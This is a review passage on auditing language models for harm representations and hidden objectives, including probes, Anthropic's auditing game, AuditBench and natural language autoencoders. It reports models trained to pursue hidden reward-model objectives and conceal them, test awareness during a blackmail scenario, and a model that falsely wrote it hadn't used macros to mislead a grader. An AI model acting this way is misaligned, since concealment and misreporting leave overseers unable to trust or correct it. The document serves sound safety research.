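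The early advantage finally disappeared on a test set in which each harmless prompt kept the sentence structure of a harmful one and changed only the harmful part. On those prompts, the probe scored near chance on the untrained model, and its score rose during training roughly as expected. The early advantage returned when the harmless prompts were paraphrases with new sentence structures, so the probe can evidently score above chance from sentence structure alone. An auditor without such matched prompts can at least run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and see how much of the score remains.

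### How similar the directions are

The seven directions remain distinct but related. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence form a fairly tight group throughout training. Discrimination and hate speech lie further from this group, and privacy is the clearest outlier. Each direction's similarity to a general harm direction changes sharply in roughly the first thousand training steps and then stays fairly flat.

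Some of this pattern is visible at initialisation, so it partly reflects the wording of the datasets. The method also adds some similarity, because it computes all seven directions by subtracting the same harmless average. Suppose two kinds of harm have average states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless average is (0, 0, 1). These three averages are orthogonal, but the harm directions are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

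Jiao and Anderson's pairs avoid this, since each kind of harm has its own safe counterparts. In their two general-purpose models, the cosine between the tool-use and harmful-content directions stayed near zero through most layers. Noisy directions would also give a cosine near zero, so Jiao and Anderson split each set of pairs in half and compared the two estimates of the same direction, which had cosines of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. The two studies compare different kinds of harm, but the choice of safe examples could account for much of the contrast between "entangled" and "nearly perpendicular".

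### What changes in post-training

Olmo's directions change most during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to answer in conversation by copying examples. All seven directions turn during this stage and stay close to their new positions in the later stages. The directions for privacy and hate speech also move somewhat closer to the one for general harm.

Maruyama and Pace found that the averages for harmful and harmless prompts shift at the same moments throughout training. This suggests that the whole representation space moves, so the turn may not show that safety training reorganised the model's representation of harm. They also don't know how many training steps separate the two checkpoints. Tracking a direction unrelated to safety, such as cooking versus sport, across the same stage would show how much of the turn is specific to harm.

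They also tested whether the finished model uses the directions, by adding them to its internal state at several strengths and counting refusals. Without any change, the model refused about 31% of a set of questions, half of them harmful and half harmless. Directions from the earliest checkpoints produced garbled text or had no reliable effect. Those from about step 100,000 onwards changed refusals modestly in the way expected, and those from after fine-tuning had much larger effects. Pushing towards harm made the model refuse far more, sometimes almost everything, while pushing away lowered refusals only a little. This is partly because refusals could rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. The chat model's refusals clearly depend on something along these directions, but nobody has shown the same for the guards' labels or unsafe tool use.

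### Equal refusals, different histories

Two models can also refuse harmful requests equally well but differ internally. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, trained pairs of models from three sizes of Qwen1.5, an older Alibaba model family. One model in each pair learned to refuse from 1,000 examples. The other first learned from 1,000 examples to comply with harmful requests, then received the same refusal training. Afterwards, every model complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 harmful requests, averaged over three training runs. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (June 2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, also reported that behavioural tests had missed internal differences between models.

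To look inside, Yang and colleagues translated internal states into words. At each layer ℓ they computed

word scores = U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

J_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final state, averaged over ordinary text. Norm is the model's final normalisation, and U is the matrix that turns final states into a score for every word. For 800 harmful prompts, they kept the 20 highest-scoring words at four points in each answer. A second language model then judged whether each word named something concrete and relevant to the request, and assigned it one of six roles.

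| Role | What the word names | Counts as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal or consequence | An intended harm, such as "misleading" in a request about lying on a job application | Yes |
| Operational method or enabler | A means, such as "phishing" or "credentials" | Yes |
| Harm recognition | The hazard, the violation or whoever needs protection | No |
| Safety control | Refusal, prevention or rescue | No |
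| Benign alternative or analysis | Legitimate education or a safe alternative | No |
| Irrelevant or unclear | Nothing with a clear function | No |

The main result is the number of dangerous words per list of 20 in the model with the harmful history, minus the number in its partner. Yang and colleagues averaged this difference over layers from 45% to 90% of the network's depth, where they expected it to show.

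| Hazard | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.025 | 0.193 | 0.071 |
| Self-directed harm | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.149 |
| Exploitation | 0.045 | 0.106 | 0.139 |
| Privacy abuse | 0.099 | 0.143 | 0.111 |
| Cyber abuse | 0.101 | 0.183 | −0.066 |
| Economic wrongdoing | 0.168 | 0.070 | 0.134 |
| Deceptive influence | 0.109 | 0.022 | 0.083 |
| Identity-targeted abuse | 0.055 | 0.029 | −0.093 |
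| Average | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Of the 24 differences, 21 are positive, but they are small. An average of 0.1 means one extra dangerous word in every ten lists, or one in 200 words. The largest difference at any single layer was 0.255, near the middle of the 4B model. The result also depends on the translation. With the simpler logit lens, which leaves out J_ℓ, the difference in the smallest model was −0.006. But using one shared J_ℓ for both models in a pair made the differences larger, so they don't come from giving each model its own translation.

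A dangerous word can be interpreted in more than one way. The judge was given only the request, its hazard category and the word, so "phishing" counts as a method whether the model is close to explaining phishing or has recognised it in order to refuse. The second interpretation is consistent with the result in Olmo, where pushing the state towards harm produced more refusals. Human annotators checked the relevance ratings and confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms, but only the language model assigned roles such as "method". The two models in a pair also wrote their own refusals, and the wording of a refusal affects the states that follow. Giving both models the same refusal would remove that difference.

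Yang and colleagues do have behavioural evidence that the histories matter. After the refusal training, they trained both models in each pair on 200 harmful examples and measured compliance again:

| Size | Refusal training only | Harmful history first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4B | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7B | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The gap is fairly clear in the two smaller models. In the largest, results varied between runs by more than the gap. In the 4B model, the gap had vanished after 800 examples. The model with the biggest internal difference also has the biggest gap, but three sizes are too few to establish a relationship.

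Part of the effect may come from extra training of any kind, rather than from the harmful content. With the batch sizes Yang and colleagues used, the harmful phase made 250 updates to the weights and the refusal phase only about 16. A control model that first had 250 updates on harmless answers would show how large that part is.

### Whether a probe carries over

An auditor would like to fit a probe once and keep using it as the model changes. To see whether this works, Maruyama and Pace took a general harm direction from one checkpoint and tested it at all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked during pretraining but got worse after fine-tuning. Directions refitted after fine-tuning worked well, so the drop was a false sign of divergence. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked in later pretraining and in the chat model. These tests used the ordinary Alpaca comparison,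 so some of the success may be due to vocabulary.

In all three guards, Jiao and Anderson's direction for one kind of harm ranked pairs of the other kind less accurately than pairs of its own kind. They repeated the test within a single benchmark to rule out differences between datasets as the cause. They first removed the direction that separates all unsafe examples from safe ones, then fitted a separate readout for each kind of harm. The readouts had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

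The method may have guaranteed the result of that second test. Suppose safe examples average (0, 0), one kind of harm averages (1, 0.2) and the other (1, −0.2), with equally many of each. The directions from the safe average to the two harm averages are very similar, with a cosine of 0.92. All unsafe examples together average (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), which are exact opposites. The same happens with any two kinds of harm if the direction removed is the difference between the safe and unsafe averages, which is how Jiao and Anderson estimate their other directions. In that case, we should expect an AUROC below 0.5 on the other kind, however much the two had in common.

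The better evidence comes from leaving one benchmark at a time out of training. The multi-layer readout on Qwen3-4B averaged 65.7 on the benchmarks left out, ahead of AgentDoG's 61.1 but far below the 86.2 it averaged when they were included. When TraceSafe was left out, the linear probe's score on it dropped from 77.5 to 41.7 and the multi-layer readout's from 86.5 to 48.3, where chance is about 50. Unsafe tool use may be readable from the model's internal state, but finding the right direction took labelled examples of that kind of hazard.

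Different models' internal states use different coordinates, so a probe must be translated before it can be moved from one model to another. Lee and Kondor point out that the translation needn't cover the whole state, because a set of eleven probes computes eleven weighted sums, and any change in the state that leaves all eleven the same doesn't affect the probes' outputs. They ran the same unlabelled texts through two models, fitted a linear map between the parts of the states that do affect the outputs, and applied probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to the other model without using any labels there. The table gives AUROCs.

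| Probe | Qwen-2.5-7B (source) | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content (BeaverTails) | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the probes transfer to Mistral, a model built by a different company. The exception is the jailbreaking probe, which detects attempts to trick a model into complying. It fails on Mistral even though it was one of the best probes in the source model. The BeaverTails probe transfers almost perfectly, but it also scores 0.632 in an untrained model, so part of what it detects is probably wording again.

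The map also shows that a set of probes can miss a harm left out of it. When Lee and Kondor left out privacy violations, the remaining eight probes captured only 1.4% of the privacy direction, although six of them detected other BeaverTails harms. This fits with privacy being the outlier in Olmo, though both results rest on the same dataset. With privacy left out, the privacy probe reached only 0.68 in Mistral, compared with 0.93 when it was transferred by a map between the complete states.

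Lee and Kondor call a probe a "silent failure" of the complete map if it scores at least 0.75 in every target model although the visible part contains less than 5% of its direction. With the full set of eleven probes, this happened for 5 of 21 concepts. The name is odd because these probes worked, but there was no sign that they would until someone collected labels. An auditor could use the complete map for its accuracy and the visible fraction to decide which probes to test first with labelled data in the new model. Jailbreaking would need a labelled test regardless, because its score dropped to 0.669 even though it was among the eleven.

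## Large language models with no separate part for each objective

Guard models and harm probes are built to detect harms that someone has already named, but a general-purpose chatbot has no list of objectives and no separate head for each one. It outputs only next-token probabilities, and its developers train it to be helpful, honest, careful and much else at once. The auditor therefore has to choose the objectives, as well as a signal and a reference measure for each.

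Reference measures are especially hard to find for honesty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic chatbot, to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. This answer is honest if the reference measure is factual accuracy, but dishonest if the measure is faithful reporting of the tool's output. Neither measure records what the model took to be true, which is needed to tell a lie from a mistake.

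In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes between truths about the input text, about what an activation encodes, and about the whole process, such as what the model intends. An auditor can check claims about the input against the transcript. But most safety questions are about intentions, and the auditor has nothing comparable to check those against.

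An audit also misses any objective the auditor didn't choose to examine. Even if the signals for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty all track what they are meant to measure, the model could be pursuing a fourth objective that an audit of those three would not find.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that nobody had told them about. To give a model such an objective, the researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why it did so.

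The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models favour.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After an open-ended phase, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

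The teams' access to the model also varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. But the data almost certainly mattered, because the teams succeeded by finding the small set of documents about reward-model biases. They could then read the full list or prompt the model for all the information it could give on the subject. A real model's training data may not contain documents that explain the model's faults.

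### What sparse autoencoders and searches contributed

A researcher on the fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. Each feature came with the training passages that activated it most, and the passages for one feature were about reward-model biases.

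Anthropic's researchers later found the same material equally well by using the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the auditors didn't need the model's activations to connect them, although the original method had at first seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

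The features were more useful when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for such a recipe finds only recipes. But some of the features active while the model was writing one were for reward-model biases, and switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. This is evidence that the model uses these features, which a search of the data can't provide.

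The method may still depend on the autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later work by Bricken and colleagues in which automated auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents.

### Open-ended audits and fixed lists

The game was less open-ended than a real audit, because the teams knew that something was wrong and had an example of it. An audit of listed objectives might also have caught some of the 52 behaviours. For example, a harmlessness test could have revealed the aversion to recommending that users see a doctor. But nobody would list chocolate in recipes as a safety objective, and testing the behaviours one at a time wouldn't reveal their common cause, which auditors can use to predict new ones.

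However, an open-ended audit gives no tracking statistic to compare across versions of the model. A failure to find an objective is also hard to interpret, because the objective may still be present, as it was when the fourth team missed it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made it possible to compare auditing tools on many more models by training 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

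| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests from a fixed list of scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

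The fixed list contained 106 scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. With the summaries, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found a bias towards animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from the summaries. A fixed list can therefore lead an auditor to miss problems that they would have found through ordinary questioning.

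None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Steering towards honesty was counterproductive because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders helped with some models. For one biased against AI regulation, they raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two tools without access to internals reached 15. In another case, the autoencoder's features indicated the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still failed to work out that the model was writing code to fit specific test cases. A stronger agent might have inferred more from the same evidence.

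### Translating activations into text

Reading features also takes time, and their labels are often unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under audit. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the average error over many activations:

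L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to smaller errors. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

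This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled explanations even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This makes the explanations readable, but it also teaches the verbaliser what such an explanation should sound like, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

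The clearest success in the audit of Opus 4.6 concerned early versions that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model switched language, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found prompts in it that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. This faulty data confirmed the hypothesis, so the researchers didn't have to trust the NLA.

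### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety testing relies on a model behaving as it would in ordinary use, but it may not do so if it recognises the test. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, and testers check whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, the model didn't blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

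To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript, and a language model graded them for signs of test awareness. A transcript counted as aware if at least one explanation showed such signs. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with under 1% for real user conversations.

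These percentages depend heavily on the one-in-50 rule. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, and a 0.5% chance would raise that to about 22%. The researchers estimated the noise from 50 transcripts of Anthropic's coding tool, two of which (4%) counted as aware. With so few transcripts, the true noise rate could plausibly be from 1% to 13%. A rate of 26% is still clearly above the noise, but one just above 5% may not be.

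Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers had no reference measure to correlate with the signal. Instead, they made changes that should raise or lower the belief. Adding a direction for test awareness to the activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Making the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic never raised the rate, although several of the differences were within the noise.

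This is good evidence that the NLA responds to something related to testing, but it does not show that the signal tracks belief. The steering direction came from prompts that told the model it was being tested, so a verbaliser that only detects the topic would respond the same way. Making an exam question sound like a casual request also removes the exam format, which the verbaliser might have been describing. This second worry is smaller because the grader was designed to ignore descriptions of format, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

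The signal can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, and even the explanations for tokens next to those mentions did not express this awareness.

### The hidden objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model from the auditing game. With only an NLA and ordinary conversation, the agent found the hidden objective in some runs without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the data. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Autoencoders trained on general text didn't reliably help in any setting.

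Most audits probably still failed. Clawdbytes (2026), a secondary source, reports that the misaligned behaviour went undetected 85% of the time, a success rate of 15% compared with a baseline of 3%.

The NLA had an advantage because the researchers trained it just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. An NLA two-thirds of the way through the network named individual biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers.

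The explanations may also come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activations it receives. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the documents about reward-model biases. It could therefore write about those biases when given an activation from a chocolate recipe, even if the activation didn't encode them. This doesn't matter for discovering the objective, but it does matter if an auditor wants to claim that the model was using that knowledge while writing the recipe.

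An NLA trained on the original Claude 3.5 Haiku could distinguish between these possibilities. This seems feasible because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, with noticeably worse reconstruction only for the largest one.

### Explanations that reconstruct well but are wrong

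NLA explanations often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one explanation included a historical source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are right more often than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by other means. In the arithmetic case, for example, a separate attribution method supported the NLA explanation that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

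Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training criterion itself is the problem, because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If the verbaliser wrote "a recipe for bread" for every chemistry text, and the reconstructor learned to turn those words into a chemistry activation, the reconstruction error would be small even though every explanation was false.

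Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the Claude NLAs probably don't rely on such a code. But an explanation in plain English can convey the general subject and still get every detail wrong.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the details matter in an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. Reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

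Denamganaï's draft reports a similar contrast for a single NLA. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. That is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, given 35 pairs and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test also assumes that the original explanation is true, so any mistakes in it make the result harder to interpret.

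Researchers disagree about whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increase. The two studies used different models and measures. Chen's remedy is to predict the full distribution of activations an explanation could describe, instead of a single best guess. Suppose one explanation fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 or +2 one-eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both get the same reward under the usual method. Chen reports that his method limits the growth of unsupported details in three model families.

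Dingeto changes the audited model instead. He adds linear heads during training so that chosen content stays readable in the activations, then checks explanations with a separate probe. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra heads. After an adversary rewrote the explanations to score well with the reconstructor, the probe still scored 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51. This safeguard is promising, but it again requires a fixed list of content chosen in advance.

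### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Testing an auditing method requires models with known hidden behaviours, and researchers usually create them by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can make the answer unusually easy to read. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and calculated

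δ_j = average of (h_after − h_before) at token j

for the first five tokens. They then translated δ_j into words and also added it to the model's activations while it wrote. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but a model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary".

An agent based on GPT-5 used these clues to investigate 33 test models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of them after asking each model up to five questions. Without the clues, it identified the purpose in only 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such clues, so a method that works on narrowly fine-tuned test models may fail on a commercial chatbot.

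Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ_j with its value from before fine-tuning. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

These traces may also help explain how Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered a secret word, in most cases, from models trained to conceal it. They applied NLAs to activation differences in these models. The 33 models that Minder and colleagues studied included models of this kind.

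*AuditBench* shows that auditing success depends heavily on how a model was trained. Averaged across tools, success was 51.3% for models trained on documents about their behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, but 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger kind. On average, tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the first group and lowered it by 3.8 points in the second.

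Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data makes the test more realistic. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, none of their agents averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means identifying the broad topic. But mixing can weaken the behaviour auditors are supposed to find. One small Llama model learned noticeably less of the false information from the mixed data, so researchers should check that the model still shows the behaviour before they blame an auditor for missing it.

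It isn't clear how much this problem affects the auditing game. Its invented documents were part of a larger training corpus, which may have weakened the traces. Anthropic could find out by calculating δ_j for the model used in the game.

### What outsiders can check

Most of these methods need the model's weights, and the successful teams in the auditing game also needed training data. Outsiders often have neither. Anthropic has released its NLA code and collaborated on trained NLAs for open models. Others can therefore study the method, but they can't rerun the audit of Opus 4.6.

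In a smaller experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward and then asked for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is useful causal evidence, but they note that the original behaviour doesn't seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

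Outsiders can still question a model. *Spilling the Beans* used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered factual questions and then truthfully said whether each answer was correct. The researchers later gave the model secret objectives in its instructions and told it not to reveal them. When asked, the fine-tuned model admitted having one, with an F1 score of 0.98, while the original model always denied it and scored 0. An objective acquired in training may be harder to report. The method also depends on what companies allow. OpenAI didn't let users write the start of a model's answer and Anthropic didn't offer fine-tuning, so the researchers couldn't compare the two techniques directly.

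Even with access, NLAs, like patching, are slow. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

### What developers use internal evidence for

Developers show how they use such evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated search of training transcripts for unusually active features. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the search found cases of manipulation, bypassed security and rule-breaking. In one case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The search picks out activity above the 99th percentile, so it would flag some transcripts even from a harmless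 model. Reviewers therefore need to read the flagged transcripts, and also check that the feature labels are accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another case from Mythos Preview's training. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The false statement was visible in the code. The NLA explanations added a possible motive by describing the line as a way to mislead a grader.

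In these examples, internal evidence helped to find and explain problems, but behavioural evidence changed Anthropic's overall risk rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

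Some arguments for a model's safety do not require an auditor to know what the model is trying to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses two: that a model is unable to cause serious harm, and that control measures would stop it from doing so.

Developers could make a more limited use of signals of test awareness, to decide how far to trust a behavioural test. If the measured rate of awareness is high, a developer can discount a good result and write a more realistic test. A low rate would not be enough to validate a test, because the NLA missed much of the awareness in the blackmail scenario. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include checks for test awareness in future pre-release audits.
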